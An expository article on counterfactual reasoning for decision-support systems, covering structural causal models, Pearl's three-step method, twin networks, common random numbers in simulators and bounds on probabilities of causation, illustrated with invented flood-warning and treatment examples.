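# Counterfactual reasoning in AI decision systems: computing, comparing and reviewing alternative strategies

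## What counterfactual questions are and where decision systems use them

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had chosen differently, given what did happen. For example, a coroner makes one in finding that a patient would have lived if the ambulance had come ten minutes sooner. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have developed exact ways to state such claims and, when they know enough, to compute them. Decision-support software now uses this work to estimate whether a different choice would have turned out better than a past decision. It also predicts the consequences of several courses of action so that a person can choose among them. People use the word "counterfactual" for both, although they require different knowledge.

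### One decision, three questions

A flood agency is watching a river that has passed its alert level. It can warn the town early in the evening or wait for a more certain forecast. After a warning, shops close and families sleep in a sports hall, and if the river doesn't flood, fewer people may heed the next warning. Suppose the agency has records of 1,000 such nights, showing how fast the river rose, what the agency did, and whether crews later had to rescue anyone. The figures in this example are invented.

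| | Warned early | Waited |
|---|---|---|
| River rising fast | 160 nights, 48 with a rescue (30%) | 40 nights, 24 with a rescue (60%) |
| River rising slowly | 80 nights, 2 with a rescue (2.5%) | 720 nights, 36 with a rescue (5%) |
| All nights | 240 nights, 50 with a rescue (21%) | 760 nights, 60 with a rescue (8%) |

Rescues followed 21% of early warnings and only 8% of decisions to wait. These figures help predict rescues, so a hospital that hears the sirens has good reason to call in staff. They would be a bad reason to stop warning people, because the agency warned mostly when the river was rising fast, and those nights were dangerous whether or not it issued a warning.

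Asking what would happen if the agency warned is a question about an intervention, written do(warn), in which someone sets the warning from outside, regardless of the river's state, and asks what follows on average. Among nights with a fast rise, rescues are half as common after a warning, and the same holds among nights with a slow rise. Fast rises make up a fifth of the nights, so warning every time would lead to a rescue on 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 8% of nights, and waiting every time on 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. This calculation assumes that, among nights with the same speed of rise, nothing else that led the agency to warn also affected the danger, which nobody can verify from the table. If the duty officer tended to warn when a lock-keeper phoned with bad news from upstream, and nobody recorded the calls, the calculation is wrong, and adding more nights of the same records would not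 correct it.

Last night the river rose fast, the agency waited, and crews pulled a family out of a ground-floor flat. Would there have been a rescue had the agency warned? The table's 30% is the rescue rate after a warning across all nights with a fast rise, but the agency now knows that last night was one of the 60% on which waiting ends in a rescue. The answer depends on how many of those nights are also among the 30% on which a warning ends in a rescue. The table can't show that overlap, because the agency either warns or waits on any given night.

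At least two explanations fit the table exactly. Warnings could only help, with rescues following a warning only on the worst nights, when they would have been needed anyway. If so, a warning would have averted the rescue on half of the nights like last night. Alternatively, the rescues that follow warnings could all be of motorists who set out for the shelter and drove into a flooded underpass, on nights when everyone would have been safe upstairs. If so, a warning last night would certainly have averted the rescue. Both explanations would also produce the same results in an experiment in which the agency tossed a coin each night to decide whether to warn.

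So each question requires more knowledge than the one before. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a prediction requires knowing only how the variables occur together. An intervention also requires knowing which variables cause which, and a counterfactual requires knowing the underlying deterministic relationships.

The gap between experiments and counterfactuals extends beyond the flood example. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved that for almost every causal system, complete knowledge of what happens under every intervention still leaves some counterfactual questions open. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. They also give two models in which a treatment has no effect on average.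 If a patient takes the treatment and dies, that patient would certainly have died without it in one model and certainly have lived in the other.

### The structural causal model

To say precisely what the two flood stories disagree about, one needs a description of the mechanism. The usual one is a structural causal model, which, in the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, has four parts: the variables that the model explains, a set of hidden variables that it does not, one equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the hidden variables. Each equation fixes its variable from that variable's direct causes and from hidden variables. For the flood agency, let R be the speed of the rise, W the warning and Y the rescue, each either 1 or 0, and let U stand for what is hidden:

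- R = f_R(U_R). The river rises fast or slowly because of rainfall and other conditions outside the model.
- W = f_W(R, U_W). The agency decides by looking at the river, with some variation from one duty officer to another.
- Y = f_Y(R, W, U_Y). Whether there is a rescue depends on the river, the warning, and everything else about the night, such as whether the pump in the underpass works or who happens to be asleep.

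Once the hidden variables have their values, the equations determine every other variable. Outcomes are uncertain only because those values are unknown. The model's diagram has an arrow to each variable from every explained variable in its equation, so here arrows run from R to W, from R to Y and from W to Y. Two models can have the same diagram but different equations, as the two flood stories do with their different functions f_Y.

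To represent the intervention do(W = 1), the analyst replaces the equation for how the agency usually sets W with W = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst makes the same replacement but keeps the hidden variables at their values in the actual case, as far as they can be inferred from what happened, and solves the equations again.

Leaving the other functions unchanged is an assumption. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call it autonomy and note that it can fail, for example when giving a treatment changes a patient's behavior in ways the model omits. Similarly, if a flood agency began to warn every time, residents might stop listening, and f_Y would then differ from the function that held when warnings were rare.

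Wang and colleagues note that the term "structural causal model" is used both by authors who require the hidden variables to be independent of one another and by authors who do not. The difference matters if the lock-keeper's calls bring unrecorded bad news from upstream. Such news would make the officer more likely to warn and the night more likely to end badly, so U_W and U_Y would be correlated, which a model that assumes independence rules out by definition. Anyone who receives a structural causal model should find out whether it assumes independence.

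Many statisticians write the same questions in potential-outcomes notation. Each night has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the agency warns and Y(0) if it waits. The effect of warning on that night is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody ever observes both terms. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it makes every causal question a question about missing data. An intervention question is about the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over many nights, which an experiment can estimate. The answer to "Would a warning have helped last night?" is the probability that Y(1) = 0 given that the river rose fast, the agency waited and Y(0) = 1.

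The two notations translate into each other. In the flood model, Y(1) is f_Y(R, 1, U_Y), the rescue equation with the warning switched on. Researchers who use potential outcomes put more emphasis on two conditions that are easy to overlook when drawing a diagram. First, the choice must be a single, well-defined action. A siren at six o'clock and a text message at eleven are different warnings. Second, one case's outcome must not depend on what was done in another. This condition fails if a neighbouring town was warned first and its residents have filled the shelter.

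### Looking forward and looking back

Before anyone acts, a decision system compares branches. Each branch is a strategy together with its predicted consequences. A strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise, such as "warn whenever the river rises fast" or "wait until the second forecast". The comparison mostly requires predicting the effects of interventions, because nothing has happened yet that it must take as given. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes interventional from counterfactual questions using the example of a car. Whether braking hard now would avoid an accident is an interventional question, the usual kind for a system that learns by trial and error, while whether the hard braking prevented the accident is a counterfactual one.

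Forward comparison is already difficult, because the available data are often records of somebody else's decisions. In a small example from the same paper, doctors give one treatment only to their oldest patients, none of whom recover, and a second treatment to everyone else. Suppose the first would cure 40% of patients if everybody received it, and the second 20%. In the records, the second has a recovery rate of 25% and the first has a rate of zero. A system that learned from these records without accounting for how the doctors chose treatments would recommend the second, which is worse.

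Some statisticians would do without counterfactuals. Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic approach relates decisions to their consequences using only quantities that somebody could in principle observe. That is usually enough for choosing among branches, but a tutorial by researchers at MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, gives an exception. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so survival rates give no reason to prefer either. Doctors would still favour A, because B kills some patients who would have lived without it. This counterfactual fact about individuals matters even though the treatment has not yet been chosen.

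Counterfactuals are mostly used to review past decisions. The MPI-SWS tutorial describes a system that takes the sequence of treatments a patient received and searches for a similar sequence under which, according to its model, the patient would have done better. There is some evidence that people benefit from this kind of thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), pilots think through what they should have done after a near-accident, as do blackjack players after losing a hand. The entry reports that people who reason this way later do better at related tasks than people who dwell on how much worse things could have been.

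A review of past decisions can also reach a different conclusion from the one the average effect suggests. In another model from the 2021 chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Doctors prescribe it mainly on a symptom that only resistant patients show, and 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone received the drug, only 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody did. The doctors had still chosen well, because among the patients who went without the drug, only about 2% of those who died would have lived with it, while roughly nine in ten of those who survived would have died. These numbers are exact because the researchers wrote the model's equations themselves, which no hospital can do for its real patients.

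Showing that another choice would have turned out better does not prove that the decision was bad, either. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which a player stands to win $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, calls heads and loses. Calling tails would have won the money this time, but heads and tails do equally well on average, so the player learns nothing useful for the next toss. Similarly, even if a warning would certainly have spared the family, that does not settle whether the flood agency should have issued one given what it knew at six o'clock.

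People often blur these distinctions. Planners speak of "running counterfactuals" when they compare branches that are still open, and many statisticians call both potential outcomes counterfactuals, although one of them is a fact after the decision. Here, "counterfactual" has the narrow meaning of a different choice in a case that has already happened. The word also has two other technical meanings. In work on explaining AI models, a "counterfactual explanation" is the smallest change to the input that would flip a model's output, such as the extra income that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one. In programs that solve games like poker, a "counterfactual value" is a player's expected payoff at a decision point, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponents' moves would lead there if the player were trying to reach it.

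### Where the ideas come from

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of what makes a counterfactual true. On his 1973 theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C. Closeness normally means keeping the past as it was until just before A, so Lewis excludes reasoning from effect back to cause. For example, the flood agency usually warns when the river is rising fast, but it doesn't follow that if it had warned on some quiet night, the river would have been rising fast and somebody would have needed rescuing. A structural causal model excludes this reasoning too, because the intervention deletes the equation that ties the warning to the river.

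Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them in 1974 to non-experimental data, where most of the difficulties lie. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, later built the structural account. His *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (2010) describes it as a generalisation of the equation systems that econometricians and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. Pearl also arranged the three questions in a "ladder of causation" that rises from seeing to doing to imagining. Philosophers have since largely adopted the structural approach, and most work on decision systems builds on it, because a computer can solve equations but has no obvious way to measure the distance between possible worlds.

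An analyst starts by computing a counterfactual in a model whose equations are known. In practice the equations are seldom known, so the next step is to find out which answers are consistent with the data. The analysis must then account for the fact that real decisions come in sequences and that other people respond to them. After that, the analyst can generate alternative strategies worth comparing, present them to the person who must choose, and check the comparison for error.

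## Computing a counterfactual in a structural model

The records of 1,000 flood nights could not show whether a warning would have averted last night's rescue, because two different rescue equations fitted them equally well. An analyst who knows the right equation and the probability of each setting of the hidden variables can work out the answer. The method has the same three steps whether the model has three equations or simulates a city, but the first step gets much harder as models grow.

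### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, writes Y_x(u) for the value that Y would take in setting u had X been x, where u gives a value to every hidden variable.

In a real case nobody knows u, but the evidence narrows it down. Let e stand for everything known about the case, including the choice that somebody actually made. Pearl's procedure for finding the probability that Y would have been y had X been x runs as follows:

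1. Abduction: update the distribution over the hidden variables from P(u) to P(u | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = x and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: solve the changed model for each u that is still possible, and add up the probabilities of those that give Y = y.

As a formula,

P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u 1[Y_x(u) = y] × P(u | e),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Because the equations are deterministic, abduction amounts to striking out every u that would not have produced e and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1.

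### A flood night with a hidden peak

A simpler model of the flood agency, again with invented figures, has one hidden variable, which is how high the river will peak. If the agency waits, a high or extreme peak causes damage. If it warns, residents move their cars and stack sandbags, and only an extreme peak causes damage. The agency must decide without any information about the peak. Last night it waited, there was damage, and the gauge was broken.

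| River | Probability beforehand | Damage if the agency waits | Damage if it warns | Probability given waiting and damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.6 | No | No | 0 |
| High | 0.3 | Yes | No | 0.75 |
| Extreme | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |

For abduction, the analyst strikes out the row for a mild river, which could not have caused the damage. The other two rows had a combined probability of 0.4, so a high river now has probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and an extreme one 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. For the action step, the analyst sets the choice to "warn". For prediction, the analyst reads the fourth column, which shows damage only if the river is extreme. Had the agency warned, damage would still have occurred with probability 0.25, so a warning would have prevented it with probability 0.75.

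Under the same model, the chance of damage after a warning was 10% before the night began. That figure averages over all nights, including the 60% on which the river stays mild and no damage occurs whatever the agency does, while the 25% averages over only the nights bad enough to cause damage when the agency waits. Both figures are correct, but a reviewer who applied the 10% to last night would conclude that a warning had a 90% chance of preventing the damage, and would judge the agency too harshly.

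The decision to wait can also be evidence about the river. In the model above it isn't, because the agency knows nothing about the peak. Suppose instead that the duty officer can partly predict the peak, and waits on every mild night, 80% of high ones and 20% of extreme ones. The probability of waiting followed by damage is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 with a high river and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 with an extreme one. A warning would have prevented the damage with probability 0.24 / 0.26, or about 92%. An analyst who updated on the damage alone would leave out the evidence from the officer's decision.

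The steps have to come in this order. If the analyst set the choice to "warn" first and then looked for cases with damage, only extreme rivers would remain and warnings would appear useless. Özçep's lecture slides, *Non-Standard Databases and Data Mining*, give a less obvious example, in which college raises a person's skill, and salary depends only on skill. Someone with a skill level of 1 who did not go to college would have had more skill and a higher salary with college. But if the analyst first sends everyone to college and then selects the people whose skill is 1, they earn the same as people with that skill who did not go, and college seems to make no difference.

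A simple test for mistakes in the code uses the consistency rule that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) derive in *Causal Inference in Statistics*. Under this rule, setting a variable to the value it actually had must return the outcome that actually occurred. Here, setting the choice back to "wait" should give damage with probability 1.

### A case with continuous quantities

The same textbook works through an example about a student called Joe. X is the time he spends in an after-school programme, H is his homework and Y is his exam score, each measured in standard deviations above the average. The equations are

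- X = U_X
- H = 0.5X + U_H
- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

with independent hidden terms. Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored if he had done twice as much homework?

Each equation has one hidden term, so the observations determine the hidden terms exactly. U_X is 0.5, U_H is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and U_Y is 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. The action step replaces the second equation with H = 2. The prediction step then gives Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

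The forecast for students in general, with the same programme time and H set to 2, would be 1.15, because U_Y averages zero. Joe's 1.90 is higher because he scored 0.75 more on the real exam than his programme time and homework would account for, and the calculation assumes he would have kept this advantage. His programme time stays at 0.5 because it is a cause of homework, so changing his homework does not affect it.

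U_H has no effect on the answer because the action deleted the equation that contains it. It would affect the answer if the question were about the programme. If Joe had spent X = 1 there, he would have done 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 = 1.25 of homework and scored 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.75 = 1.95.

Özçep's slides state a theorem that gives a shortcut for linear models. The counterfactual outcome equals the actual outcome plus the effect of one unit times the size of the change. For Joe, that is 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 1.90. The shortcut works because one more unit of homework has the same effect on every student. It doesn't work for the flood model, where a warning changes the outcome when the river level is high but not when it is extreme.

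### Larger models

An analyst can list every setting of the hidden variables when there are only three settings, but forty hidden variables with three values each have about 12 billion billion. Balke and Pearl (1997), in *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, warn against updating each variable separately, because evidence makes hidden variables depend on one another even if they were independent beforehand. Suppose a cellar floods if the river is high (probability 0.3) or the pump fails (probability 0.2). After a flood, the chance of a high river rises to 68% and the chance of a failed pump to 45%. Treating these as independent would leave a 17% chance that the river was low and the pump was working, but the cellar could not have flooded in that case.

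Balke and Pearl's solution is now known as a twin network. The analyst draws the model's diagram twice, once for the actual world and once for the hypothetical one, and connects both copies to a single set of hidden variables. The analyst enters the evidence in the actual copy, then cuts the arrows into the changed variable in the hypothetical copy and sets that variable's value. Standard software for probabilistic networks then computes the probability of the outcome in the hypothetical copy, accounting for the dependence between hidden variables. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) proves that this construction gives the same distribution as the three steps, provided the equations have a unique solution.

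*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) illustrates the method with a small circuit that adds two binary digits, using one gate for the sum and another for the carry. With one input on and the other off, both outputs are zero, although the sum should be one. The counterfactual question is whether the circuit would have given the right answer with both inputs on. In the twin network, the health of each gate is a hidden variable shared by both worlds. Any fault in the actual world is therefore also present in the hypothetical one, where it may or may not make the answer wrong.

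There is a limit to how much doubling the network slows computation. Standard algorithms take time that grows exponentially with a network's treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables are connected. Han and colleagues proved that if the original network has treewidth w, its twin has treewidth at most 2w + 1. Computing a counterfactual therefore takes at most about the square of the time needed for an ordinary query, and in their tests on random models the gap was smaller on average.

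That result assumes the hidden variables are already specified, and specifying them can be difficult. Balke and Pearl show that however many unknown factors affect a variable, the analyst can group them by the response they produce. A yes-or-no cause and a yes-or-no effect have four possible response patterns: never damage, damage only after waiting, damage only after a warning, and always damage. The flood model above gives the third pattern, in which the warning itself causes the damage, a probability of zero and uses the other three. Two yes-or-no causes produce 16 patterns and five produce more than four billion, so in practice the analyst has to assume some simpler form for the equation.

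When exact calculation is infeasible, the analyst can estimate the counterfactual by sampling. *MultiVerse* (2019) describes a version of the three steps for probabilistic programs, which are models written as code that includes random draws. The program draws many settings of the hidden variables and gives each a weight w_i based on how well it explains the evidence. It then applies the change to every sample, recomputes whatever depends on it, and takes the weighted average Σ w_i f(s′_i) / Σ w_i, where s′_i is the changed sample and f is the quantity of interest, such as 1 for damage and 0 for none.

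In the flood model, about 6,000 of 10,000 draws would be mild rivers with weight zero. That is acceptable here, but if the evidence were a one-in-a-million event, hardly any draws would match it. Importance sampling instead draws mostly from settings that are plausible given the evidence and corrects for this in the weights. For example, the analyst could draw high and extreme rivers in equal numbers and weight them by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The high rivers then carry 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the total weight, which is the correct share. When the program recomputes the later variables, it must reuse their hidden terms, because drawing new ones would make that part of the answer a forecast instead of a counterfactual.

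For images and other data with thousands of dimensions, nobody can write the equations by hand. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, trained neural networks to serve as the equations and tested them on synthetic images of handwritten digits and on brain scans. One of their tools is the normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into data through reversible steps. For abduction, the analyst runs the network in reverse to recover the noise from the observed value and its causes. Where this is impractical, a second network estimates the distribution of the noise. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the method needs a fully specified causal model and assumes that no unobserved factor affects two of its variables at once.

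Reversible networks return a single answer even when the real process allows more than one. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes this problem, which arises when two values of the noise fit the same observation. Suppose Y = |X + U|, and we observe X = 0 and Y = 1. U could be 1 or −1, so had X been 1, Y would have been either 2 or 0. A network that can match each observation to only one value of U will report one of these answers without indicating that the other is possible. For a brain scan, the answer can't be checked, because nobody can scan the same brain as it would have been with a different history.

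### Rerunning a simulator

Many agencies and companies already have a simulator of the system they manage. Its rules serve as the equations and its random draws as the hidden variables. If the case under review is itself a simulated run and its draws were saved, abduction is already done, so the analyst changes the action and reruns the simulator with the same draws. For a real event, the analyst must first find draws that reproduce what happened, for instance by weighting many runs as described above. Two runs with an arbitrary shared set of draws compare the actions in a hypothetical case that may have little in common with the real event.

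Modellers usually try to share the draws by rerunning a scenario with the same seed, the starting number from which most simulators generate a fixed sequence of random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows how this fails in a model of two people who cannot infect each other. The program uses its first random number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, it uses the second for the incubation period and the third to decide whether person 2 catches it. If person 1 is vaccinated and the first number no longer leads to an infection, the program skips the incubation period and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2's outcome may therefore change, although nothing in the model connects the two people.

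In a model with thousands of people, skipping one random draw can shift every later one. A purely beneficial measure such as a vaccine can then appear to increase disease, according to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024). Averages over many runs with different seeds are still correct, but statements about individuals, such as "this infection was preventable", lose their meaning because the runs with and without the measure no longer share the same conditions.

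The remedy is to tie each random number to the event it decides instead of to its place in the sequence. Buffalo and colleagues compute each number from the seed and a label such as "infection, person 2", so skipping one event doesn't change the numbers for the others. Klein and colleagues give every type of decision its own sequence and every simulated person a fixed place in it. In some applications this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold, because chance differences no longer masked the effect. Buffalo and colleagues also suggest testing the model by adding a placebo that uses up extra random numbers but changes nothing else, then comparing the results with the original run. Any difference shows that the draws are misaligned, although a match doesn't prove that they are aligned.

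Someone still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs, which Buffalo and colleagues regard as a modelling decision that software cannot make. Suppose a patient's appointment is with different nurses in the two runs, and both nurses pose the same modelled risk. If the label identifies the appointment, the patient gets the same random draw in both runs. If it identifies the patient and the nurse, the second run uses a new draw, and there is no counterfactual for that patient's infection. The label should also leave out anything that the action might change, such as the number of cases that day, or the draws will again fail to match between runs.

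The counterfactual answer also depends on how the program uses a draw. Simulators commonly let an event happen if a number between 0 and 1 falls below the event's probability. For a fast-rising river, where the rescue rates are 60% after waiting and 30% after a warning, this rule builds in the explanation that warnings can only help, because every number that leads to a rescue after a warning also leads to one after waiting. If the programmer had instead used numbers above 0.7 for rescues after a warning, the rates would be the same, but the program would build in the rival explanation that a warning would have averted every rescue that followed waiting. The next section covers rival models that fit the same records.

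### What the analyst should write down

Manning's *The general counterfactual inference algorithm*, a textbook chapter, points out that the procedure can answer any counterfactual question once there is a structural model, and that errors in the model carry over into the answer. A reviewer can look for those errors only if the analyst has recorded what went into the calculation:

- The variables, with definitions exact enough to apply to a real night: how much water counts as damage, and by what hour a message counts as a warning. The list should say which variables somebody observed in this case. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, the line between observed and hidden depends on who is looking, and an analyst with a working river gauge would not need to infer the peak at all.
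- The diagram, including the arrows that are missing. Leaving out the arrow from the river to the agency's decision is what separated 75% from 92%.
- The equations, and where each came from. It matters whether "a warning does not help on an extreme river" is an engineer's finding or a convenient assumption.
- The distribution of the hidden variables, along with the effect of changing it. If high and extreme rivers each had a probability of 0.2, waiting would still lead to damage on 40% of nights, but a warning would have prevented last night's damage with a probability of only 50%. An agency that had never issued a warning could not tell the two distributions apart from its own records.
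- What the calculation holds fixed between the two worlds. The river's peak belongs on this list, as do the labels for random draws if there is a simulator. Anything that the warning would have changed, such as the traffic on the road to the shelter, does not belong there and has to be recomputed.

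## When data do not settle a counterfactual: bounds and assumptions

An analyst who fits a model to real records, like the programmer of the flood simulator, can choose between mechanisms that predict the same rates but give different counterfactual answers. The analyst can report the whole range of answers consistent with the records, or can narrow the range by adding an assumption about the mechanism, but must then justify that assumption.

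### Two models that agree on every experiment

In a small example from *Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, 2026), a hidden number U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and action a produces the outcome Y(a) = U. The alternative action a′ produces Y(a′) = U in one model and Y(a′) = 1 − U in the other. Because 1 − U is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each action gives the same distribution of outcomes in both models, so an experiment with one action per case cannot distinguish them. But if someone took action a and the outcome was 0.9, a′ would have given 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second.

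World models are programs that learn to predict the next state of a system from its present state and an action. They usually train on factual transitions, which record what followed the action somebody took. Balestriero and colleagues proved that this training cannot settle the counterfactual question of what would have followed a different action, regardless of the size of the program or the amount of data.

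The proof applies even to the normalising flows of the previous section, although these recover the noise behind an observed outcome. An analyst can relabel the noise for one action only, for example by replacing every value u with 1 − u. Because u and 1 − u are equally likely, the network still predicts the same distribution of outcomes for each action and fits the records equally well, but its counterfactual answers change. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a given noise value represents the same hidden conditions under both actions.

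Experimenters can sometimes settle a counterfactual that the available data do not. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) studies systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of an input in the same case, which makes some counterfactual actions possible in practice. It requires the analyst to state which of these actions an experimenter can carry out, because many counterfactuals can be defined mathematically but have no corresponding experiment.

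### A range for one decision

In a randomised trial, option A succeeded 60% of the time and option B 40%. One participant received B, and it failed. Would A have succeeded?

Every case belongs to one of four types: both options would succeed, only A would, only B would, or neither would. Let s be the share of cases in which both would succeed. A succeeds in 60% of cases and B in 40%, so the share in which only A would succeed is 0.6 − s, and the share in which only B would is 0.4 − s. The four shares must add up to 1, so the share in which neither would succeed is also s. Since no share can be negative, s can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the trial data cannot narrow that range.

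B fails in the "only A" and "neither" cases, which together make up 60% of the total. The chance that A would have succeeded where B failed is therefore (0.6 − s) / 0.6.

| | A never does worse than B | The two outcomes are independent | A succeeds exactly where B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would succeed (s) | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Only A would | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Only B would | 0% | 16% | 40% |
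| Neither would | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Chance that A would have succeeded | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1 |

All three columns reproduce the trial's results exactly, and the first and last give the lowest and highest possible answers. In the middle column, s is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The middle answer equals A's success rate in the trial, 0.6. It is correct only if the outcomes of A and B are independent, which is as much an assumption as those behind the other two columns. If both options tend to fail in difficult cases, this case was probably a difficult one because B failed, and A's chance of success is below 0.6.

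The flood agency's rescue rates are 60% after waiting and 30% after a warning. With these rates, the same calculation gives a chance of between 1/2 and 1 that a warning would have averted last night's rescue. The two explanations in the first section correspond to the ends of this range.

A larger trial would make the figures of 60% and 40% more certain, but it would not narrow the range, because s could still vary. Knowing more about each case does help, as Dawid and Senn (2023) show in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. Suppose half the trial's cases were mild and half severe. A succeeded in 90% of mild cases and B in 80%, while in severe cases A succeeded in 30% and B never did. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%.

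If the case under review was severe, the chance that A would have succeeded is exactly 30%, because B always fails in severe cases and its failure therefore adds no information about this one. If the case was mild, the chance is between 50% and 100%. Even if nobody recorded the case's severity, the trial data narrow the range from 33–100% to 33–42%, because five-sixths of B's failures in the trial were severe cases.

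### Probabilities of causation

The computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out such ranges for three quantities:

- The probability of necessity. Given that someone made choice x and outcome y followed, how likely is it that y would not have happened without x?
- The probability of sufficiency. Given that neither x nor y happened, how likely is it that x would have produced y?
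- The probability of necessity and sufficiency. How likely is it that y would happen with x and would not happen without it?

Whether waiting caused last night's rescue is a question of necessity, and whether A would have succeeded where B failed is a question of sufficiency. When the choice was as good as random, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of the outcome with x divided by its rate without x. Waiting doubles the rate of rescues on fast-rising nights, so RR is 2 and the lower bound is 1/2, as before.

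Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before they find that an exposure "more probably than not" caused an illness. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability that the exposure caused the illness is above one half, while a relative risk of 1.5 guarantees only that it is at least one third. With a relative risk of 1.5, the true probability could still be 90%, so a claimant could lose a case they would have won if the mechanism were fully known.

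If someone chose x for reasons that also bear on the outcome, as the duty officer did when a lock-keeper phoned, the analyst needs both an experiment and records of what happened when people chose for themselves. The unknowns are eight shares, one for each combination of the four types and the two choices. The experiment and the records fix certain sums of these shares. The analyst can then find the two ends of the range with a linear programme, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under such constraints. These bounds are sharp, meaning that only more data or stronger assumptions can narrow them.

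Monotonicity is the assumption that A never does worse than B in any case. Analysts often rely on it because it makes the lower bound the exact answer. It is also partly testable, because if it holds, moving everyone to A cannot reduce the number of successes and moving everyone to B cannot increase it. The success rate when people choose for themselves must therefore lie between the trial's rates for B and A. A rate outside that interval means that A harms some people or that the trial and the records cover different populations. A rate inside it is consistent with monotonicity but doesn't prove it.

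Most real problems have more variables than one choice and one outcome. In general, the analyst searches over every structural model that reproduces the data and satisfies the stated assumptions, and reports the smallest and largest answers found. There are infinitely many such models, since the hidden variables could take any form. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) makes the search possible by proving that, if the observed variables have finitely many values, models whose hidden variables also have finitely many values can represent every counterfactual distribution that the causal diagram allows. The analyst can therefore search only these canonical models without missing any possible answer. They extend Balke and Pearl's method of grouping hidden factors by the response they produce.

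The search still takes a lot of computation. If two hidden variables are independent, the analyst has to multiply their probabilities, and the problem stops being linear. The 2021 paper therefore approximates the range by random sampling, and *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) examines when the easier linear form still applies. For choices and outcomes with any finite number of values, *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that a set of ready-made formulas is sharp, so an analyst who has only experimental data and ordinary records can use them instead of searching. An analyst who knows some of the causal structure can add it as a constraint and obtain a tighter range, as in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

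### Stating the untestable part separately

Some reviewers need a single answer, but no calculation can supply one if the range is wide. De Lara (2025) argues in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* that the analyst should then explicitly choose how a case's outcomes under different actions are related. In an ordinary structural model, this choice is implicit in the equations, and changing the equations often changes the testable predictions too.

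De Lara's example is an invented trial in which a health score depends on the dose of a drug. The average score is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, and individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is about 2.8 below the average for that dose. What would she have scored at dose 6?

Three models that predict the same results for any trial can still give different estimates of what this patient would have scored at a different dose. The first keeps her rank among patients, so she stays 2.8 below average and scores about 6.9. The second reverses the ranks, which puts her 2.8 above average, at about 12.6. The third treats each patient's scores as a random curve in which nearby doses give similar results. In that model, about 60% of her shortfall carries over, and her score would have been around 8.0, give or take 0.8.

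The first model adds a noise term to the average, as most analysts would do by default. De Lara points out that this form already fixes every counterfactual. His alternative describes the model in two parts. The first part contains the distribution of outcomes under each dose, which a trial can check. The second contains only the link between one person's outcomes at different doses. Analysts do not estimate this link from data, and they can replace it without changing the first part.

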